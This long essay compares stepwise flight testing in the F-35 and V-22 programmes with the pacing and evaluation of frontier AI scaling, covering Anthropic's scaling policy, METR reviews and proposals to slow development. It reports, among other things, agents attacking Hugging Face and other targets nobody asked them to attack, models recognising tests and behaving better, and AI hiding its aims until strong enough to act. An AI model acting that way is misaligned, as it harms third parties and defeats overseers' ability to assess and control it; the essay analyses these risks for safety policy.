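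DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2017 reports that managers had reviewed the remaining mission-systems tests twice and deleted points each time. Some were surplus, but others were important, including points for testing the gun's accuracy against other aircraft and for checking the simulator that operational testers planned to use. DOT&E concluded that skipping build-up tests had created a shortage of necessary data and "proved to be inefficient". It had opposed the plan from the start and had no second F-35 programme for comparison, but the problems it listed were the ones it had predicted a year earlier.

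### What it cost to finish late

In early 2017 the programme office expected developmental testing to end in October, five months late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) used the programme's past performance to estimate May 2018, and DOT&E had estimated July 2018 for mission systems. The last flight took place on 11 April 2018 (The War Zone, 2018), six months later than the programme office had expected. This was somewhat earlier than the two outside estimates, perhaps partly because of the deleted points.

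GAO published the assumptions behind the two forecasts. The table's last column shows how much longer the work takes if one assumption changes from the programme's figure to GAO's and the other two stay the same.

| Assumption | Programme office | GAO | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points flown per month | 384 | 220 | 75% |
| New points added | 42% | 63% | 15% |
| Points deleted | 13% | 10.8% | 3% |

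Deletions were a minor part of the disagreement. Even if managers had deleted nothing, the programme office's own forecast would have included only 15% more work. The pace of flying mattered much more, and immature software was one of the things slowing it.

The programme office estimated that it would need another $532 million to complete development, while GAO expected more than $1.7 billion. AINonline's *GAO, F-35 Program Differ on Completing Development Phase* (2017) reports that the office rejected GAO's figure, and BloombergQuint reported the office's view that existing F-35 funds could cover the $532 million. GAO's forecast of the date was nearly right, but this doesn't prove that its cost estimate was correct.

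Dividing each estimate by its months of delay gives about $106 million and $142 million a month. Both figures are probably too high, because the delay was only one contributor to the totals. At 220 points a month, they work out to roughly half a million dollars or more per point. Points become very expensive when a whole development programme has to stay open until the last ones are done, so managers have a strong reason to look for some to drop.

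### The case for cutting

Delay also affects the people waiting for the aircraft. The Marine Corps wanted the V-22 to replace helicopters that had entered service in the early 1960s, and some of the special-operations helicopters due for replacement were 30 years old on average. These aircraft were becoming less reliable and more expensive to maintain, and they couldn't perform some of the missions. But DOT&E found that the V-22 was less reliable in its trials than the CH-46, one of the helicopters it was meant to replace. The panel recommended continuing with the V-22 despite the crashes, but at a low rate of production until engineers had fixed its problems.

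The F-35 programme had another reason to hurry, because factories were building the aircraft while pilots were still testing it. DOT&E expected more than 600 to be built by the time operational trials ended in 2019. The later a test finds a fault, the more finished aircraft need repair. This is a good reason to test sooner, and managers can use it to defend a shorter test plan, but building aircraft during testing also makes any fault the tests miss more expensive. Slowing production would make both test delays and missed faults less expensive.

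Lockheed Martin's F-35 manager called the completed test programme the most comprehensive, rigorous and safe of its kind in aviation history. By then pilots had flown more than 9,200 test flights and 65,000 test points. The programme was very large even after the deletions, but its size doesn't show whether the right points were deleted.

Some cuts seem to have been harmless. In February 2014 the F-35 team compared the test plans for several early versions of the software with the plan for Block 2B, the version it was about to release. It kept only the test points that Block 2B needed and eliminated about 840. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2014 puts the saving at about four months of testing and reports no resulting harm. Block 2B still came out late and with faults, but DOT&E traced the delay and faults to other causes.

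DOT&E, whose job is to insist on testing, also proposed a cut that year. It advised the programme to cancel a whole operational evaluation of Block 2B because preparing for it would have delayed the final software. The programme agreed and used the aircraft for smaller assessments instead.

These examples come from the same troubled programme as the bad ones, so they are weak evidence of how often cuts succeed elsewhere. Auditors mostly write about programmes that are late, over budget or dangerous, and they have little to report when a team drops a few redundant points without trouble. Published cases therefore probably make cutting look riskier than it is.

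### Two kinds of cut

A team can drop a build-up point because it already knows the result, or because it has run out of time. The table compares the main cuts by what the teams relied on in place of the missing tests.

| Cut | Reason | What the team relied on instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22, from 103 conditions to 33 | Cost and schedule | A general limit on descent, and simulators | Crash well outside the limit; role of the cut uncertain |
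| F-35, 2007 | Contractor's reserve | End points, laboratories and a flying test bed | Programme added flights by 2010; effect of the cut unclear |
| F-35, 2014 | Schedule | The Block 2B test plan | About four months saved; no reported harm |
| F-35, 2016–17 | Schedule | Complex missions and data from older software | Gaps in the data |

Both the 2014 team and the V-22's managers were behind schedule, so schedule pressure doesn't distinguish the good cuts from the bad ones. The pressure seems to have made the 2014 team look for duplicates that it could have removed earlier. That team could show that its plan still covered what Block 2B needed. The V-22's managers had no substitute for the tests they cut, because the simulator didn't reproduce the loss of control that pilots would later meet.

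To check whether a build-up point is redundant, a team can write down the result it expects and ask what it would do if the result were different. If no plausible result would change the next step, the point is redundant. If a bad result would stop the programme or change the flight manual, the team needs good grounds for its prediction before cutting the point, such as a long run of flight data that matched the model. It can also ask whether it would cut the same point if it were on schedule.

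The V-22 shows that engineers need to predict how an aircraft will behave at a limit as well as where the limit lies. In 1999 they already knew roughly where vortex ring state began, and later tests proved them right, but they had not predicted that the aircraft would roll. A manager could have argued at the time that further descent tests were redundant because the boundary was already known.

Schedule pressure also tends to build when there is reason to trust predictions less. A programme often falls behind because the aircraft keeps behaving in ways its engineers didn't expect, as the F-35 did with its weapons-bay doors and software. Each surprise adds tests and increases the pressure to drop others, but it is also a sign that the model is less reliable than the team had thought.

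## How large are the steps in AI scaling, and what is checked at each?

AI developers also scale up in steps, and some have promised to test for dangerous capabilities as they do. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a numerical limit on how far it would scale up between tests. By 2026 it had replaced that limit with a time-based schedule.

### What counts as a step

A developer can make a system more capable by training a model with more computation or by improving the training methods so that the same computation produces a better model. It can also give a trained model extra fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), tools such as a web browser, or permission to work longer without a person checking.

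Effective compute combines computation and better methods in one figure. Anthropic (2023) defined it in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as roughly the computation a model would have needed if training techniques hadn't improved. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic gives the example of a company that uses three times as much computation and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold. Developers estimate the figure from results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

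This scale is a poor measure of the risk that tools and autonomy add. A model that can edit a company's code and run overnight could do more damage than the same model in a chat window, even though the computation used to train it hasn't changed.

### The fourfold rule

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Testers looked for models that would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and for models with early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a set of tasks.

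Anthropic aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer", meaning that its tests should trigger when a model had only about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Training could then continue if the stronger security measures for the next level were ready. If they weren't, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether it was a false alarm. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

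The buffer had to be larger than the interval because a model could fall just short of the trigger at one check and have nearly four times as much effective compute by the next. That would leave a factor of only about 1.5 before the danger point. Training was supposed to continue during the tests, so the results had to arrive before effective compute grew by another 50%.

Testers might not have long. Suppose a model only just misses the trigger, and its successor is trained at a steady pace over 100 days to 16 times its effective compute. The successor reaches four times the earlier model's level on day 25 and six times on day 37 or 38, which gives the testers about 12 days. Starting at a twofold rise, around day 12, would give them about 25 days. Anthropic said it might move to twofold intervals when the risks were greater.

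### How long a step lasts

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes log 4 / log 10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. At that average pace, the three-month tests would come due first, after growth of about 1.8 times. The compute trigger matters because growth isn't smooth. A company may go months without a larger model and then pass several multiples within one training run.

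Other developers chose different testing intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months and rises sixfold in 9.3 months. The companies were worried about broadly similar dangers, so the different intervals suggest that nobody had a firm way to work out the right one.

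### Why four?

In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, one reader asked why the company had chosen a fourfold gap between tests. The reader accepted that proper tests take a lot of effort, but thought that a great deal could go unnoticed within a gap that wide when models are very large. The reader would have been very keen to know the capabilities of a half-trained model with three times the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

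The policy's testing protocol explains why the interval should be smaller than the buffer, but it doesn't explain the choice of four. The three-month tests would have limited how long such a model went unexamined, but not how capable it became in that time.

Multiplying compute by a fixed ratio also doesn't improve a model's abilities by a fixed amount. For example, a harmful task might have ten parts that must all succeed, and each fourfold rise in compute might halve the chance of failing at any one part. As that chance falls from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. The first step adds about 10 percentage points and the third adds 25. A tester who saw the model fail 99 times in 100 might consider it harmless, but two steps later it would succeed about a third of the time. It would still be rated safe if the threshold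 for danger were a 50% success rate.

Real capabilities may change more smoothly than this, or less smoothly. In 2024 Anthropic thought uncertainty about its buffer posed little risk for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its case on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

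### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval, which covers accumulated improvements after training, from three months to six. The company had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

The revision also dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic concluded that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how far below a dangerous level a model needed to be. The company had already fallen short of its own rule, since the tests in one area of risk hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. Its staff would now have to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. Some readers objected that this left too much to the judgement of executives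 with a commercial interest in releasing models. Others replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its tests either.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, removed the compute interval altogether. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's evidence about what its models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards work. The policy sets out four areas of concern:

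- chemical and biological weapons of known kinds
- new chemical and biological weapons
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- AI that automates research, including AI research itself

Anthropic argued for the wider rewrite on the grounds that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while competitors with weaker protections went ahead. The company would therefore no longer promise to meet its recommendations for the whole industry on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this abandons a commitment to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

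Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the three-to-six-month schedule and lets each report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days. Anthropic itself judges what counts as significant in both cases. It may test more often than it reports, and it publishes separate documents, called system cards, with new models.

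Unlike a fixed compute interval, a fixed calendar interval allows larger steps when progress speeds up. The table shows how much effective compute grows between reports at three rates of progress. Version 3.4 uses ninefold annual growth to illustrate normal progress and 81-fold growth to illustrate progress at double that rate.

| Growth in one year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold rise |
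|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 7.2 months |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3.8 months |

At the normal rate, even a six-month gap allows a smaller increase than the old fourfold step. At double that rate, the same gap allows a ninefold increase, more than twice the old step. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to detect this acceleration, so the company would most need its extra analyses when its regular schedule is least suitable.

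The threshold has also changed. In February it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic had specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough that overall progress only held steady. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

### What a check costs

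Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed training to continue during the tests. Training would have to stop only if there was a warning and the right safeguards were not in place. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

Testing seems to take fairly little computation. The 2023 policy assumed that someone might spend up to 1% of a model's training cost on improving it, and testers were meant to make a comparable effort to draw out its abilities. If every check used 1% of the computation spent so far, testing the 100-day run at four and 16 times its predecessor's computation would add about 1.25% to the total. Testing at every doubling would add about 1.9%.

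Skilled people and time are scarcer. Anthropic expected serious tests to be very time-consuming, partly because the model would probably need fine-tuning first. A half-trained model is especially hard to test because it hasn't had the later training that would show what it can do. Before releasing a model at its next risk level, the company also wanted outside experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from it.

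On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviews its first year and lists problems that arose when testing time ran short. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company says the delay improved the results because teams could work on getting the model to perform at its best. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model as a result.

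More frequent checks can make each check worse if testers are rushed, and a test that underestimates a model gives false reassurance no matter how often testers repeat it. Companies can prevent the rush by lengthening the interval between checks, hiring more testers, or holding back training until testers finish, though a company in a race has reasons to avoid the last two.

Pressure can also shorten the tests before a release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests the company already knows how to run, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

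### Can the tests find the danger?

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, warned that tests may therefore systematically underestimate models. It also raised the possibility that a model might appear to share its developers' aims when it doesn't. Anthropic's August 2026 report acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

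Some tests have become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. By August its best task-based tests in this area had saturated, according to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show how far they are from a threshold beyond what it measures.

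METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then published an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

In October, three METR researchers examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing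 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but made no redactions. The finding matters for the size of the next step because limited capability is the one safeguard that scaling removes. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough harm, a low-risk verdict on one model is little evidence that a successor with several times the effective compute will be safe.

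METR had much more access for its work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

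These reviews also arrived late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its findings on automated research 16 weeks later, on 5 November. With tenfold annual growth, effective compute doubles in that time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, tried a faster approach. It assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month, regardless of when any company trained or released a model.

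More frequent reports would help only if each report's conclusions could hold until the next one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they can. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and Anthropic's reports can be six months apart.

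## Is slower AI scaling worth its cost?

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

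Amodei (2026) had given his reasons in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents, during a test, had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

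He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Today's models can do both well enough to be useful for research. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities.

In November he still rejected a full stop, but proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to set the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

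### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, tested these measures in its computer model of an AI takeoff, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this effect, but not by much.

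The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The project's model has many more parts, but the example shows how a six-week postponement can delay progress by only days. If the postponed model turned out to be the first dangerous one, the delay could be much closer to six weeks.

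The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps applying it, because it delays every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model to a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They found that each wait slows research little, because the model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter measure, a cap on the share of its computing that a company can use to make AI more capable.

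| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
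| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Only the cap comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) would combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period's benefits last longer.

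The two-to-three-day figure measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It excludes what Anthropic does with the six weeks, the 100 staff who changed jobs, and any effect on rivals. During those weeks, better security could stop someone from stealing the new model, and better alignment could make it safer whenever it arrives. Amodei emphasizes the effect on rivals. He says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Lifland also sees some value in practicing, since a company that has tried a 14-day wait may find a longer one easier.

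### People who die during the wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that waiting leads to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die soon without it.

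Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone, their remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

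The 97% figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want smaller steps want to launch later.

Bostrom's second model asks how long to wait. Before launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research lowers it by the same proportion every year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then:

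E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The wait that gives the most years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If a launch today carries a 20% risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r = 0.105), the best wait is about eight months. If the rist starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year and miss the benefits.

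The waits in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The second column follows from the formula, which gives the same launch risk whatever the starting risk.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
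| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day in a world of about 8.2 billion people is 0.76% a year. At that rate, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, or perhaps nine allowing for the aging of people alive today. A preference for benefits that come sooner also lengthens the wait in this model, because it shrinks the value of those distant centuries. With a 3% yearly discount, eight months becomes 2.6 years.

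Leaving out future generations matters even more. Bostrom defers their interests to later work, and says his earlier research found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

His argument is therefore much stronger against waits of many decades than against anything Anthropic has done. If everything superintelligence could offer came six weeks later, about 7 million people would die in the meantime, or 0.09% of the world's population. A delay of that length would save more of the world's population than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than roughly 0.09 percentage points. If the real delay is two or three days, it would need to lower that chance by around 0.005 points.

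Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios it's best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is the same idea as accelerated titration. By that reasoning, it's better to wait after training than before it, though two weeks is a short wait. But a company has to secure its computers before there is anything on them to steal, which is a good reason to delay training.

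It may also be possible to reduce the risk without much delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from customers to safety research, especially early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. Slowing capability research as well improved the result by at most one percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumption about how fast safety research works, and nobody knows the real speed. Even if they are right, a company facing a 51% chance of catastrophe would still have strong reason to stop.

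### Overhang

Another objection is that a pause can make the next step larger. If companies stop training large models while others keep making chips and improving algorithms, unused capacity builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. The first model after the pause can use all of it at once. Bostrom warns that this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker models in between. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed to what institutions can handle.

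Anthropic uses ninefold yearly growth in effective compute to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a year's pause in training would allow a ninefold jump afterwards, more than twice the company's old fourfold step. If algorithm research also stopped, only computing would keep growing, and the jump would be threefold. A six-week delay would allow a jump of only about 1.3 times.

A company could use the overhang in steps, though. After a year's pause, it could train a model with twice the old effective compute, test it, and then double again. But rivals would be tempted to skip those steps, so whoever enforced the pause would have to enforce the restart too. Larsen and Dean's cap has a similar weakness. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. It still has all its chips, and could move them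 back to capability research on the day the cap ended.

Some opponents of a pause expect it to drive investors away rather than create an overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end. Investors scare easily and might not return, the argument goes, so humanity could lose its best chance of building superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If investors did leave, far fewer chips would pile up. The two objections therefore can't both hold at full strength, because an overhang requires continued investment.

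In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks a permanent stop is unlikely because people wouldn't forget something so valuable. She compares worrying about one to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never being warm again. In her view, slowing AI too much would do far less harm than slowing it too little. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's count of deaths unless the risk of catastrophe is high or future generations matter a great deal, and many people who want a pause believe both.

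### Losing the lead

AI companies mostly cite competition as their reason for not slowing down alone, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down.

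Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks very substantial in such a race. Six weeks would be 12% to 23% of the lead over China, but two or three days would be less than 2%. If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay gains little time but also gives up little of the lead. Anthropic might still lose some customers, but investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

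In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against one company pausing alone. Irving thinks a company could announce that it had stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research, and move those staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would start again, which limits the loss. One company can also define a pause for itself far more easily than several can negotiate one.

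Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause and use some of its lead for safety work, since the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the lead is only a few months.

Slowing American companies would probably slow Chinese ones too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from, and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. The US lead would therefore shrink by less than the length of the slowdown, though this effect doesn't help against a country that can make the same progress alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the US has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

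Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic makes the race worse by staying in front to set a good example, because this pushes others to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and says a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

A company that is ahead may also have selfish reasons to want a speed limit. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed a limit, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

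### What smaller steps are for

OpenAI was an early advocate of a gradual approach. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four sizes over nine months, each two to three times as large as the one before, so that people could look for misuse along the way. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing steadily stronger models would let people and institutions adapt and keep everything from depending on a single launch. This argument for early and frequent releases put no limit on what the company trained.

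OpenAI's leaders have since moved towards supporting limits. Karpf reports that Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on measurable limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI.

Scaling in more steps gives companies more chances to notice problems while they are still small. For example, the attack on Hugging Face revealed a dangerous tendency in agents too weak to do serious harm. If companies had gone straight to much stronger agents, the first sign of that tendency might have been a disaster. But the attack did harm Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

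Institutions need calendar time more than they need small steps. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes all day to say hello. Ten small steps in a month give a legislature no more time than one large step in the same month. A company that tests more often but trains just as fast may catch more faults, but it gives no extra time to people who have to write laws, repair software or prepare hospitals. A waiting period helps a little both with catching faults and with giving these people time.

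### If danger gives no warning

Smaller steps help people notice a problem only if it starts small. Wing flutter is sometimes severe from the start. An AI system might also hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, in which case the results would look good at every step until the last.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei's plan to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, though he thought the driver should stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. Even if research halted during each wait, six more generations of models would add only 84 days of delay.

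The comparison assumes that the fog won't lift. If it might, driving more slowly helps, because the driver has more time before reaching the edge. Similarly, in Bostrom's formula, waiting gains nothing if there is no safety progress, which leaves a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Amodei expects an extra year or two to make a great difference, because researchers can now learn so much from current models. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, which is far longer than any American lead over China.

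People who want to stop AI scaling propose different terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom's paper criticises, call for a worldwide ban. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments seek an international deal. If China refused, the project would have companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Its longer-term proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

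Bostrom tried adding safety tests to his model. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with an 80% chance fails 80% of the time. If the risk didn't change between tests, five passes in a row would be over 1,800 times as likely at a risk of 10% as at 80%, but only 1.8 times as likely at 10% as at 20%. The tests therefore identify terrible systems but provide little information about moderately dangerous ones. They still improve the outcome, because people can launch early after passes and wait after failures. But the model assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. If the most dangerous ones are also the best at passing, more tests make people more confident without reducing the risk.

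### Surgery and aeroplanes

Bostrom's surgery patient, patients in a first drug trial and test pilots all agree to risk their own lives. Launching superintelligence would be one decision for everyone, including people who would refuse. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. An average life expectancy can't settle that disagreement, just as a doctor can't operate on one patient because most of the ward would agree to it. People who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the delay either, but a government can at least lengthen or shorten a delay as it learns more.

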